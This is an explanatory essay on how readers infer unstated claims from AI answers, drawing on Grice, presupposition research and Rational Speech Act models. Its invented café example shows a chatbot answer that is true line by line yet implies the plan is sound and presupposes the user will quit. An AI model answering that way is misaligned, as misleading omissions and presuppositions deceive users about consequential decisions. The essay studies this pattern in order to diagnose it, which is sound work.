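# How users infer unstated claims from AI-generated answers

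## What an answer states and what it leaves the reader to infer

People who read a chatbot's answer usually infer more than it states. For example, an answer may name two strengths of a plan and no weaknesses, leading the reader to conclude that the plan has no weaknesses worth mentioning. Philosophers and linguists have studied such unstated claims since the 1960s, mostly in conversation between people. This work belongs to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey by using words in a particular situation, as distinct from semantics, the study of what the words themselves mean. The concepts also apply to AI-generated answers, though few experiments have tested them there.

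In an invented exchange, a user asks a chatbot, "I've drafted a plan for a café. Should I quit my job and open it?" The chatbot replies, "Your plan has a clear concept and a busy location. Some new cafés make a profit in their first year. When you hand in your notice, ask about unused leave."

Every statement in this reply could be true, but the reply would still mislead the user if the plan leaves out the rent and most cafés of this type lose money for two years.

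### What the words say

The literal content of an answer is what its sentences mean once the reader knows what the words refer to. The philosopher Paul Grice, whose work founded the modern study of unstated claims, used "say" in roughly this narrow sense. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". To know what the speaker has said, a listener must know what the words mean, who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool.

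By this measure the café answer contains very little. Its first sentence attributes two features to the plan. Its second is true whether nine in ten new cafés make a profit in their first year or only one in fifty does. Its third is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false.

A writer who asserts a sentence is also committed to what it entails. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "Your plan has a clear concept and a busy location" entails "Your plan has a busy location", so a writer who asserts the first cannot deny the second without self-contradiction.

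A statement can be true and still mislead. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, quotes Grice's 1961 remark that a statement's "suggestio falsi" (suggestion of something false) "is perfectly compatible with its literal truth". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." If she does not have to work, she has lied. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she may have misled Alan without lying.

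### Implicature and presupposition

Grice coined the word "implicature" for a claim that a speaker conveys by saying something else. In his opening example, one person asks how a mutual friend is doing in his new job at a bank. The other replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker never says that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, or that the colleagues are treacherous, but he may have conveyed either. Such a claim comes from the speaker's choice to make that remark, in those words and in that context, rather than from the literal meaning of the words.

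The implicature of the remark about prison depends on its setting. Grice called an implicature generalized when a form of words carries it in most settings. The best-known kind is the scalar implicature, in which a reader infers from a weaker word, such as "some", that a stronger word on the same scale, such as "most" or "all", does not hold. Someone checking an answer can search the text for "some" but can't find an omission that way.

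Grice also recognised implicatures that a word's meaning fixes. In his example "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" commits the speaker to a link between nationality and courage, although the speaker has not said, in the narrow sense, that one follows from the other. A chatbot that wrote "Your location is busy, and the café will therefore do well" would convey a link between the location and the café's success in the same way. The café answer has no such word, so its implicatures are all conversational, which means that they depend on the exchange in which the sentences occur.

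A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted, and the words and constructions that introduce it are called triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists among these the verbs "know" and "stop", definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister", and time clauses that begin with "before", "after" or "since". The user had asked whether to resign, but "When you hand in your notice" works like those time clauses. It ties the advice to the time of the resignation and presupposes that the user will resign. "If you hand in your notice" would have left the question open.

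Presuppositions are often harmless. For example, "your plan" presupposes that the user has a plan, which causes no problem if the user has just mentioned one. But when the presupposed claim is new, a reader may accept it without comment and treat it as already agreed, which linguists call accommodation.

### Grice's maxims

Grice's explanation of implicature starts from the observation that people talk for some shared purpose and expect each other's remarks to serve it. The rule behind this expectation, which he called the cooperative principle, is to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage of the conversation. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle, with names that echo Kant.

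- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and put things in order.

He compared these to what people expect of a helper in a garage or kitchen. Someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. Someone who needs sugar does not expect salt, and someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book. People also expect the helper to work without undue delay.

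Speakers fall short of the maxims in different ways, with different effects on the listener. A speaker may openly opt out ("my lips are sealed"). Two maxims may clash, as when a speaker cannot be more informative without guessing. A speaker may also break a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for a reason, which Grice called flouting. His example is a teacher's letter about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. He knows the pupil and knows that the committee wants more information, so the committee concludes that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. Finally, a speaker may break a maxim quietly, which Grice noted is liable to mislead.

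Like the teacher's letter, the café answer praises some things and omits others that matter more. Most users would probably draw the opposite conclusion from it, though, because the committee can see that the teacher is withholding something he must know, while the user has no sign that anything is being withheld. The user expects a cooperative adviser to mention any serious flaw, and so infers from the omission that there is none. If the plan does have a flaw that a competent adviser would have spotted, the answer violates the maxim of quantity without making the violation obvious. A suspicious user could still read the answer as faint praise, as the committee reads the letter.

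### From cooperation to an unstated claim

In Grice's simplest case, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut or out of petrol. The driver has no reason to think the passer-by unhelpful, so he infers that the passer-by thinks the garage is open, or at least may be. The passer-by can see that the driver will infer this and does nothing to stop him.

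The same reasoning leads from the café answer to the claim that quitting is advisable:

1. The user asked whether to quit. The answer names two strengths, adds a fact about profits and gives a tip about resigning.
2. Nothing suggests that the answer avoids the question.
3. These remarks bear on the question only if together they amount to a yes.
4. The answer could easily have included "but don't quit yet", and it does not.
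5. So the answer is yes.

Readers seldom go through such steps consciously. Grice required only that a listener be able to work out the implicature, even if in practice the listener grasps it at once. The steps describe the reader's reasoning and require only that the reader treat the answer as the work of a cooperative speaker, so they apply whether or not a chatbot can mean anything.

The inference from "some" to "not all" also requires the assumption that the speaker knows the facts. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, explain the reasoning with the sentence "Some of the students passed the exam". The listener assumes that the speaker is trying to be informative, that she knows all the results, and that "all" would have been relevant and more informative. Her choice of "some" then suggests that she believes not all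 of the students passed.

In the café answer, the claim "most new cafés make a profit in their first year" (M) would have been more useful to the user than the sentence with "some", and just as short. Because the answer leaves M out, the reader can conclude only that the speaker does not believe M. To conclude that the speaker believes M is false, the reader must also assume that the speaker has a view on the matter, and so believes either M or its denial. Without that assumption, the reader gets an ignorance implicature, that the speaker does not know whether M is true. In Grice's example, a traveller asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker does not know the town.

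Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, tested whether people draw more of these inferences when their partner is cooperative and knowledgeable. They analysed the choices of 195 people in an online card game. In the critical rounds, participants read a description such as "some of the symbols are stars" and chose between a face-up card showing only stars and a covered card. Participants who chose the covered card had taken "some" to exclude "all". Ninety-five participants believed they were playing with another person, although the researchers had programmed the responses in advance, and the other 100 had no partner. The group with a partner drew more implicatures overall. Because that group thought their partner was human, the result does not establish what happens when people know they are reading a machine's answer.

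A well-known weakness of Grice's account is that it generates too many inferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature explains. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" has also chosen not to say "Several athletes smoke" or "13% of all athletes smoke", both of which would have been more informative. By the same reasoning, the speaker should convey that it is not the case that several athletes smoke, and that the figure is not 13%. People rarely if ever draw those conclusions. The step from "some" to "not all" looks convincing because everyone already knows the conclusion it should reach. How often people draw such inferences also depends on the words. Hu and colleagues report earlier experiments in which the share of people who drew the inference ranged from 4% for "ugly" (so not "hideous") to 100% for "sometimes" (so not "always"), and researchers now use formal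 models to try to predict this variation. An analyst who works through the maxims therefore gets candidate claims, which only evidence from readers can confirm.

Another objection is that speakers convey unstated claims even when nobody thinks they are being cooperative. A prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was at the bank on the day of the robbery, and he replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." Everyone in court understands that he is denying he was at the bank, including those who assume he is trying to deceive them. Similarly, a user who distrusts chatbots may well understand the café answer as encouragement without believing it.

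### Telling the kinds apart

*Diagnosing different kinds of meaning* (Potts, 2024) gives a chart for sorting claims. The first test is whether the speaker can cancel the claim, or at least suspend it. If so, the claim is a conversational implicature. If not, the next step is to negate the sentence. If the speaker is still committed to the claim after negation, it belongs to the class that includes presuppositions. Otherwise, it is an ordinary entailment.

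A speaker cancels an implicature by explicitly denying it, which does not contradict the original statement, as in "Some new cafés make a profit in their first year; in fact, most do." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the passer-by in Grice's example could likewise have added that he did not know whether the garage was open.

A presupposition survives when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. "When you hand in your notice, ask about unused leave" presupposes that the reader will resign. So do "When you hand in your notice, don't ask about unused leave" and "When you hand in your notice, will you ask about unused leave?" If the writer adds "but you won't be handing in your notice" to the first sentence, a reader can only take the addition as a retraction.

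A speaker can't make a claim and then cancel or deny what it entails. For example, "Your plan has a clear concept and a busy location, but its location isn't busy" is a contradiction. Negating the original claim does remove the commitment, because someone who denies that the plan has both features has not said that the location is busy.

Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, warns that none of the usual properties of implicatures provides a fail-safe test. Relying on negation alone can also mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, which makes the suggestion look like a presupposition. But "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not suggest this, and "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't tried it. The entry on presupposition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends trying several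 constructions.

Paraphrasing a remark helps to locate the source of a claim it implies. Most implicatures come from a remark's content rather than its phrasing, so a paraphrase with the same content usually keeps them. For example, "Some new cafés make a profit in their first year" suggests that most do not, and so does "There are new cafés that make a profit in their first year."

### The unstated claims of the café answer

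With these tools it is possible to list what the café answer may convey beyond its literal content.

| Unstated claim | Words that give rise to it | Kind | Test it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new cafés do not make a profit in their first year | "Some new cafés" | Scalar implicature | Cancellation: "Some, in fact most, new cafés make a profit in their first year" |
| The plan has no serious flaw | Two strengths in the first sentence, and no weakness anywhere | Implicature from omission (quantity) | Cancellation: "It also has a serious flaw: it leaves out the rent" |
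| Quitting is advisable | The whole answer, as a reply to "Should I quit my job and open it?" | Implicature from relevance (relation) | Cancellation: "None of this means that you should quit" |
| The user will resign | "When you hand in your notice" | Presupposition | Survives negation: "When you hand in your notice, don't ask about unused leave" |
| The system has assessed the plan and has grounds for its verdict | The act of judging, in "Your plan has a clear concept and a busy location" | Implicature from the demand for evidence (quality) | Cancellation: "though I am only repeating your own description" |

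The implied claim that the system has assessed the plan is the easiest to overlook, because no particular word conveys it. Readers infer it because the answer judges the plan, and a cooperative speaker does not judge without evidence. The suggestion that the speaker has tried the pie arises in much the same way. "Your plan does not have a clear concept" would imply just as strongly that the system had examined the plan, while "Does your plan have a clear concept?" would not. The example leaves open whether the user pasted the plan into the conversation. If the user did not, the claim is false regardless of the café's merits.

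The claims also support one another. "None of this means that you should quit" fits after the second sentence of the answer. It is still consistent after the third, since people do resign against advice, but it reads oddly next to a clause that treats the resignation as settled.

The sentence about profits supports two conflicting inferences. The word "some" suggests "not most", which is a reason for caution. But the sentence follows praise and replies to "Should I quit?", so a reader who looks for its relevance will naturally take it as a reason to go ahead. Which inference prevails may depend on the question the reader takes the sentence to answer, which linguists call the question under discussion. Porrini and colleagues describe a case where the usual inference from "some" is unlikely to arise. John is severely allergic to the peanuts in some cookies, and people are discussing why he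 feels ill. "John ate some of the cookies" explains the illness, and it doesn't matter whether he ate them all. A user who wonders whether a first-year profit is possible at all is in a similar position. This user learns from "some" that it is possible, and may never think of "not most". A user who wants to know the odds has more reason to notice it.

### Implicit content and implicit responsibility

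Unstated claims also differ in what the writer leaves implicit. In *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, the linguist Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri (2016) distinguishes two kinds of implicits, drawing on his work on Italian advertising and political propaganda. Implicits of content leave part of the message for the reader to build. They include implicatures and vague expressions. A hotel that promises "you will enjoy your stay in Tenerife" makes one reader think of dinners and another of the beach, and nobody can show the promise to be false. Implicits of responsibility put the content into words but conceal the act of asserting it. They include presuppositions and topics, which are the parts of a sentence that the speaker treats as already under discussion. For example, a politician said that an idea of Europe "which hasn't worked" had failed, presenting the poor record as common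 knowledge before he asserted anything.

The café answer contains both types. The user has to infer that the plan has no serious flaw and decide what "busy" means, since the word could also describe a street full of commuters who never stop. By contrast, the answer explicitly mentions the resignation, but it doesn't assert that the user will or should resign, a claim the user could have disputed.

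Lombardi Vallauri argues that readers challenge both types less than open assertions. A reader who works out a claim feels that he reached it himself. In the 2006 Italian election campaign, right-wing parties put up posters that read "Inheritance tax again? No, thanks". The posters stated only that the Right rejected the tax. Voters supplied the accusation that the Left would bring it back, and did not blame the Right for making it. A presupposed claim escapes challenge because the reader takes it as already known and sees no need to check it again. One advertisement read "When you choose a healthy lifestyle, you take care of yourself". The assertion is a truism, and Lombardi Vallauri thinks the slogan's real purpose is to convey that "you" do choose a healthy lifestyle. The café answer's advice about unused leave has the same construction.

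A presupposition may or may not be meant to persuade, and the construction alone does not reveal which. Lombardi Vallauri holds that presuppositions primarily save effort on what the listener already knows, as when "your plan" presupposes that the listener has a plan. Speakers then extend them to details that are new but innocent. "After visiting Sweden, we spent some time in Denmark" also informs the listener of the visit to Sweden. Presuppositions help to persuade only when speakers extend them further, to doubtful claims. A "when" clause in a chatbot's answer may be there only to save words, but it still presupposes a decision that the user has not made.

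His advertisements and posters show how professionals use these devices, but he interprets them himself and does not measure their effect on buyers or voters. He relies on laboratory work for the claim that people examine presupposed content less closely. When experimenters asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, almost everyone answered "two" and failed to notice that the story is about Noah. In a later variant, people tended to catch the error when the sentence put Moses in focus ("It was Moses who...") and to miss it when he was part of the background. These results support the claim about attention, but they are weaker evidence that a presupposition could lead someone to accept a decision as large as leaving a job, because most people think harder about such a decision than about a question like this.

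Lombardi Vallauri also expects these devices to work better on mass audiences than in private conversation. A mass audience can't reply to a poster, and its silence looks like agreement. A chatbot user can object at once by saying, "I haven't decided to hand in my notice," but only if they notice that the answer has treated the matter as decided.

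## Predicting which unstated claims readers will draw

The café answer can convey at least five unstated claims, but few readers will draw all of them. Experiments on conversation between people suggest that what readers infer depends on the question they want answered and on how readily they think of something else the writer could have said. It also depends on how informed and helpful they believe the writer to be.

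### The question under discussion

The linguist Craige Roberts holds that an assertion answers a question, spoken or unspoken. As Cummins and Rohde (2015) explain in *Evoking Context with Contrastive Stress*, that question has a set of possible answers, and a stronger statement is relevant only if it is in that set. In their example, someone asks whether anyone can cover for them next week and is told, "Kate or Rob will be available." The word "or" often suggests "not both", but here the questioner needs only one stand-in. The stronger statement, "Kate and Rob will be available", is therefore not relevant, and listeners tend not to infer that it is false.

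*Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) distinguishes upper-bound questions, such as "Do most new cafés make a profit in their first year?", from lower-bound questions, such as "Do any new cafés make a profit in their first year?" The reply "some do" suggests "not most do" only after the first question.

Cummins and Rohde describe an experiment by Zondervan and colleagues in which people read the reply "Some pizzas were delivered" after either "Were all pizzas delivered?" or "Were some pizzas delivered?" Readers concluded more often that not all the pizzas had been delivered when the question contained "all". Cummins and Rohde see two problems with this comparison. The question with "all" explicitly shows readers the stronger word. The question with "some" could have been answered with a plain "yes", so readers may have wondered whether the person replying was being fully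 cooperative.

*Expectations in implicatures*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ginige Batlle and Rohde, reports a similar comparison with 35 people and 840 responses. In one item, Manu says of Toby's house, "It's small," in reply to either "Toby's house is tiny, right?" or "Have you been to Toby's house?" Participants judged whether Manu could be conveying that the house is tiny. Across items, they drew the implicature (here, that the house is not tiny) more often when the question contained the stronger word.

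The researchers found a similar shift for manner implicatures, which arise from unusually roundabout wording. For example, Ethan says that it looks as if someone went to John's head "with electric-powered cutting implements". People were more likely to take this as criticism after "Is John's haircut any good?" than after "Anything new with John?" The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. In the scalar example, the question again contains the stronger word, "tiny", so it could have affected readers by reminding them of that word as well as by changing what was relevant.

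Cummins and Rohde avoided that problem by leaving the question out. They played people recorded sentences and varied only which word the speaker stressed. Listeners drew more scalar implicatures when the speaker stressed the weaker adjective, even though they hadn't heard the stronger one. Stress suggests which question a sentence answers. It also affected presuppositions. "John didn't quit smoking" normally presupposes that John used to smoke. With the stress on "smoking", it seems to answer "What did John quit?", and listeners become less sure that he ever smoked. A written answer has no audible stress, so readers have to infer the question from their prompt, the headings and the surrounding sentences.

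### Salience of the alternative

A reader can rule out an unspoken alternative only if it comes to mind in some form. Hu and colleagues tested whether expectations about the alternative predict how often people draw an inference. They started with 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. The linguist Judith Degen had asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how similar each sentence was to a version with "some, but not all". A high rating means the original already conveyed "not all". People gave a high rating to "I like some country music" and a low one to a sentence about helping people "appreciate some of the things that we have here".

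Hu and colleagues then used BERT, an early language model, to estimate how expected the word "all" was after "some, but not" in each sentence. The less expected it was, the weaker the inference tended to be, with a correlation of −0.40. A second measure, which also gave weight to words with meanings close to "all", had a correlation of −0.43. Each measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in inference strength between sentences. Other features of the sentence, such as the wording "some of the", remained useful predictors alongside expectation.

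The team repeated the analysis on 148 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", from four earlier sets of experiments. Expectation of the exact stronger word predicted people's inferences in only one set. The measure that included similar meanings predicted them in three, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42. The exception was the set with the fewest participants, 28. The pair "big" and "enormous" illustrates the difference between the measures. After "The elephant is big, but not", the language model GPT-2 gave "huge" a high probability and "enormous" a low one, although both words express the same stronger idea. This suggests that readers of the café answer need not think of the exact word "most", since "usually" or "the majority" would also work.

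These are correlations, so researchers have tested whether salience causes the inference by showing people the alternative first. *Salient alternatives facilitate implicatures* (Bott and Frisson, 2022) reports two experiments, each with 38 students, who judged whether sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" were true or false. That sentence is false only if "some" excludes "all". Participants who had just judged a sentence like "All lions are mammals" took about 1.6 seconds on average to answer "false", compared with 1.8 or 1.9 seconds after other sentences. They did not answer "false" more often, but there may have been little room for an increase, because the researchers had trained them to give that answer and between 75% and 87% of responses were already "false".

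Porrini and colleagues included a similar test in their card game. Before some of the critical rounds, participants saw two rounds with the fuller description, such as one with "all" in place of "some". This had no clear effect on how often they later took "some" to mean "not all", but it made them more likely to take descriptions such as "There is a star" to mean that the card showed nothing else. The alternative to "a star" ("a star and a moon", say) comes from the situation, while people who read "some" think of "all" even without the earlier rounds.

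Salience may therefore matter most for omissions. Nothing in the café answer brings the rent to mind, so a user who has never thought about it has no specific unspoken sentence to rule out, though they may still come away believing that the plan is sound. A user who was already worried about the rent is more likely to notice the omission and conclude that the rent is fine.

### The speaker's knowledge and cooperativeness

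In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) varied what a speaker knew and asked 50 people to interpret what she said. In one scenario, Laura has received three letters at a company where letters almost always contain cheques. She says how many of the three she has looked at, and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. They bet more on two cheques than on three when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two.

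Some participants did not accept the set-up. Even when Laura had looked at only one letter, participants bet $27 on average that she knew the exact number of cheques. The main analysis therefore kept only the trials in which people believed what the researchers intended about her knowledge. This left 32 of the 50 participants for the one-letter scenario and 29 for the two-letter scenario. The effect was large enough to show in these smaller groups.

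The result suggests that a writer can weaken an unwanted inference by saying that the evidence is partial. For example, "In the one survey I found, some new cafés made a profit in their first year" gives the reader less reason to conclude that most do not.

The effect of cooperativeness is harder to isolate. Porrini and colleagues repeated their card game with 110 people, 56 of whom believed that another player had written the descriptions. Those 56 again drew more implicatures, at roughly twice the odds of the group without a partner. But the instructions described the partner as both knowing the winning card and trying to help, so the experiment cannot show which belief mattered. The researchers cite an earlier study by Dulcinati that separates the two, in which people drew more implicatures from a virtual partner presented as a teammate than from one presented as a competitor. Yildirim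 and colleagues found that people also adjust to a speaker's habits, and interpret "some" differently if the speaker has regularly given less information than she could. Experiments with AI speakers address the separate question of whether readers credit a chatbot with knowledge and good will.

### The Rational Speech Act model

Goodman and Stuhlmüller derived their predictions from the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. The model assumes that speakers choose words to inform a listener and that listeners know this. A listener can therefore infer the facts that would have led a speaker to choose those words.

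In a small version for the café answer, either most new cafés make a profit in their first year or only a minority do, and the two states are equally likely. The speaker can say that "some" do or that "most" do. "Some" is true in both states, but "most" is true only in the first.

1. Imagine a literal listener who takes the words at face value. On hearing "some", this listener gives each state a probability of 0.5. On hearing "most", the listener gives the "most" state a probability of 1.
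2. A speaker who knows the facts chooses each sentence in proportion to its informativeness, meaning the probability that the literal listener would then give to the true state. If only a minority of cafés make a profit, "some" scores 0.5 and "most" scores 0, so the speaker always says "some". If most cafés make a profit, "some" scores 0.5 and "most" scores 1. The speaker then says "some" with probability 0.5/1.5, which is 1/3.
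3. A pragmatic listener hears "some" and applies Bayes' rule, which weights each state by its prior probability and by how likely the speaker was to say "some" in it:

P(minority | "some") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Hearing "some" raises the listener's probability that "most" was false from 0.5 to 0.75, even though "some" is true in both states. The remaining 0.25 is the probability that "most" was true and the speaker said "some" anyway.

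How far the listener's belief shifts also depends on how reliably speakers choose the most informative true sentence. Goodman and Stuhlmüller represent this reliability by raising informativeness to a power, α, which is 1 in the calculation above and higher for more reliable speakers. Their participants' bets fitted an α of 3.4, which would raise the café figure to about 0.92.

What users infer also depends on their prior beliefs. With α at 1, the word "some" triples any prior odds in favour of the minority state. A user who began 80% sure that most new cafés make a profit would then give the minority state a probability of about 0.43, and so would still think that most do. Prior beliefs can also produce what looks like an implicature. Hu and colleagues give the example of a film that started at 2:30. Everyone concludes that it did not also finish at 2:30, but they know this from their experience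 of films, without needing to wonder why the speaker avoided the word "finished".

The basic model takes for granted that the speaker considered saying "most". A simple extension, made here for illustration, drops that assumption. Let a be the probability that "most" was in play. If it was not, the speaker says "some" in either state. In the "most" state, the probability of hearing "some" is then a × 1/3 + (1 − a), which simplifies to 1 − 2a/3. In the minority state it is still 1. With equal priors, the pragmatic listener gives the minority state this probability:

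P(minority | "some") = 1 / (2 − 2a/3)

The result is 0.75 when a is 1 and 0.60 when a is 0.5. It is 0.50 when a is 0, because a listener who is sure that "most" was never an option learns nothing from its absence.

Hu and colleagues discuss another way to model this uncertainty, in which the listener works out a conclusion for each possible set of alternatives and averages the results. At a = 0.5 this gives 0.625. The formula above gives a slightly lower figure because it accounts for the fact that hearing "some" is a reason to suspect the speaker never considered "most".

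A speaker's ignorance has the same effect as low salience. A speaker who does not know how most cafés fare cannot safely say "most", so says "some" in both states. If "most" is certain to be salient, k, the probability that the speaker knows the facts, replaces a in the formula. If knowledge and salience are both uncertain and independent, the product of k and a replaces a. When k and a are both 0.5, the listener's probability is only about 0.55.

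The predictions of Goodman and Stuhlmüller's full model had a correlation of 0.96 with their participants' average bets. They had adjusted α and the prior to fit the same data, so this correlation is better evidence that the model can reproduce the pattern than that it would predict new results. When they instead used each participant's own stated beliefs and kept every trial, the median correlation for individual participants was 0.75.

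### Defaults, relevance and probabilities

RSA is one of several competing explanations of how people get from "some" to "not all". Stephen Levinson and others hold that certain implicatures arise by default, so a reader of "some" automatically infers "not all" and drops that inference only if the context conflicts with it. A related account attributes the inference to grammar. As Porrini and colleagues describe it, the sentence may contain a silent "only", so that "some" means "only some".

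Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986, holds that readers expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it, and that they stop interpreting once they reach a reading that meets this expectation. The theory has no default inference. A hopeful user may stop at "a first-year profit is possible", while a user who wants to know the odds will need a more informative reading and go on to infer "not most". A default theorist would expect both users to infer "not most", though the hopeful one might drop it afterwards.

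The experiment with Laura's letters counts against a simple default, because the inference varied with what Laura knew. Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that a default theory could add a rule that cancels the inference when the speaker is ignorant. Their second experiment, with another 50 people, makes such a rule harder to state. Laura looks at two of the three letters and says that one of the letters contains a cheque. A listener can infer that the other letter she opened was empty, so there cannot be three cheques, but the unopened letter may still contain one. Participants bet more on one cheque than on three, but not reliably more on one than on two. RSA predicts this partial inference, whereas a rule that either keeps or cancels "exactly one" does not.

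Evidence from timing is less clear. Bott and Noveck found that people were slower to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" when they drew the implicature than when they took "some" literally, which would be surprising if people drew the implicature automatically. According to Bott and Frisson, some later studies found the same delay and others did not, and researchers disagree about its cause. In Bott and Frisson's own experiments, people responded faster after an "all" sentence, which suggests that part of the delay occurs because people are not aware enough of the alternative.

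Ginige Batlle and Rohde also gave their dialogues to ChatGPT 5.2 to interpret, collecting 1,416 responses from 59 runs. The preceding question strongly affected how the model interpreted roundabout phrases but made much less difference to scalar words, whereas people's responses shifted by similar amounts for both. The authors think the model's handling of scalar words fits a default account better than a context-driven one. In *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, Trott reports a similar result from an informal test of a much older model, using only the letter scenario. GPT-3 answered that two letters had cheques whether Laura had opened one letter or all three. An analyst who asks a language model which claims readers will draw should check its predictions against people's responses, especially where the reader's question is likely to matter.

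The evidence favours accounts in which context strongly influences what readers believe after finishing an answer. A default inference that readers quickly abandon would have little effect on their final beliefs anyway. The experiments do not distinguish between relevance theory and RSA, since both predict that the speaker's knowledge and the purpose of the exchange matter. RSA has the practical advantage of making numerical predictions that experiments can test, but a modeller must first list what the speaker could have said.

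### Where the alternatives come from

Goodman and Stuhlmüller gave their model the words "none", "some" and "all", and noted that how people arrive at such a list did not matter for their results, but in other cases it matters a great deal. Suppose the café's adviser could also have said "some, but not most". This is true only in the minority state, so a literal listener would give that state a probability of 1. A speaker in the minority state would now choose it twice as often as plain "some", so the probability of plain "some" falls to 1/3. That is also its probability in the "most" state, so hearing plain "some" leaves the listener's probability for the minority state at 0.5.

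Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Adding one phrase to the list of alternatives stops the model from predicting an inference that people do draw. A common remedy is to exclude alternatives that are more complex than the speaker's words, or to have the model penalize the speaker for longer phrases. Hu and colleagues prefer to treat the list as uncertain and let context make some alternatives more probable than others. Each remedy restores the familiar result for "some", but an analyst still can't use any of them to work out what to list for an answer that praises a plan and omits the rent.

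*Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) notes that RSA studies typically work with highly restricted sets of alternatives, partly because alternatives are hard to enumerate. Researchers have begun to generate them with language models. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which extends RSA to figurative language, had a model complete the speaker's line 50 times for each scenario. It also used the probability the model gave to each completion to estimate how likely a speaker was to say it.

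Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke tested this approach in more detail in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026). In their system, language models propose and judge alternatives, while fixed rules carry out the reasoning. One case study used pairs of sentences such as "Black Bart killed the sheriff" and "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The longer wording suggests that something about the death was unusual. The system proposed ordinary ways to describe a typical and an unusual killing, and ruled out a reading if a simpler sentence would have expressed it. In 15 such scenarios, it chose the expected reading about 80% of the time for both wordings. The language model alone almost always chose the typical reading, even for the longer wording.

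People rated the proposed alternatives about as natural as sentences the researchers had written for the same situations. The judging steps were less reliable. The component that compared the complexity of two sentences was sensitive to the wording of its instructions.

Another case study included faint praise, such as Betsy replying "Alex sang a song" when asked how Alex's performance at a talent show went. The system checked which of Grice's maxims the reply might violate, then proposed interpretations, such as that the performance was dull. Averaged over three language models, it matched people's choices better than a single prompt to the same models did, though most of the gain came from the two weaker models. The system also flagged almost every maxim as violated, which human judges did much less often. A version that skipped the maxims and only proposed interpretations still beat the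 single prompt.

This work makes the list of alternatives less dependent on a modeller who already knows which inference it should produce. But people's ratings show only that a speaker could naturally say a proposed sentence, not that readers had it in mind, which is what *a* stands for in the café model. A language model might readily produce "Your plan leaves out the rent" as an alternative to the café answer when the user would never have thought of it.

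### Long answers

A chatbot's answer may run to many paragraphs and touch on several questions. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (2025) reviews theories that treat a text as a series of replies to questions, most of them unspoken. In Roberts's version, the open questions form a stack, and a writer can pursue a larger question through smaller ones that each contribute part of its answer. In the café example, the larger question is the user's, whether to quit and open the café. The smaller questions include whether the plan is good, how likely a profit is, and what to do about unused leave. Other theories infer a question for each segment of the text.

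If this is right, readers of a long answer should agree more about its overall verdict than about its details. The user typed the main question, so readers can keep it in mind throughout and take every paragraph as part of the reply. The smaller questions are mostly unstated, so readers may infer different ones, as with the sentence about profits.

Headings should reduce this variation because they make the smaller questions explicit. Readers have more reason to infer "not most" from "some" under the heading "How likely is a first-year profit?" than in a paragraph of encouragement. An earlier sentence may have a similar effect. If the answer has already stated that most new restaurants make a profit, the reader has more reason to notice that the sentence about cafés uses only "some".

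Headings should also strengthen what readers infer from omissions. The café model applies here if "the plan leaves out the rent" replaces "most". Silence about the rent is compatible with both a sound plan and a flawed one, but the statement is true only of the flawed one. Suppose the reader starts out undecided and believes the writer would have noticed the flaw. If a heading such as "Risks" raises from 0.5 to 1 the chance that the reader expects rent to come up, the probability that the rent is fine rises from 0.60 to 0.75. An answer that lists four minor risks could therefore mislead this reader about the rent more than an answer that never mentions risk.

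These predictions extend results from exchanges of one or two sentences, and the numbers depend on the simplified model. To test the predictions directly, researchers would have to ask readers which question they thought each part of an answer addressed and what they concluded from it.

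## Whether readers treat a chatbot as a speaker who implies things

Readers infer "not most" from "some" because of what they believe about the speaker, above all that she knows the facts and chose her words to help the reader. They may not believe this of a chatbot. If they don't, they should draw fewer such inferences from its answers than from the same sentences written by a person. An analyst who relies on experiments with human speakers would then overestimate what chatbot users infer.

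### A reference game with ChatGPT as the speaker

*Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024) tested this with a reference game, in which a speaker sends a message about one of several objects and a listener works out which one. Forty native English speakers played the listener, and the researchers told them that ChatGPT had sent the messages.

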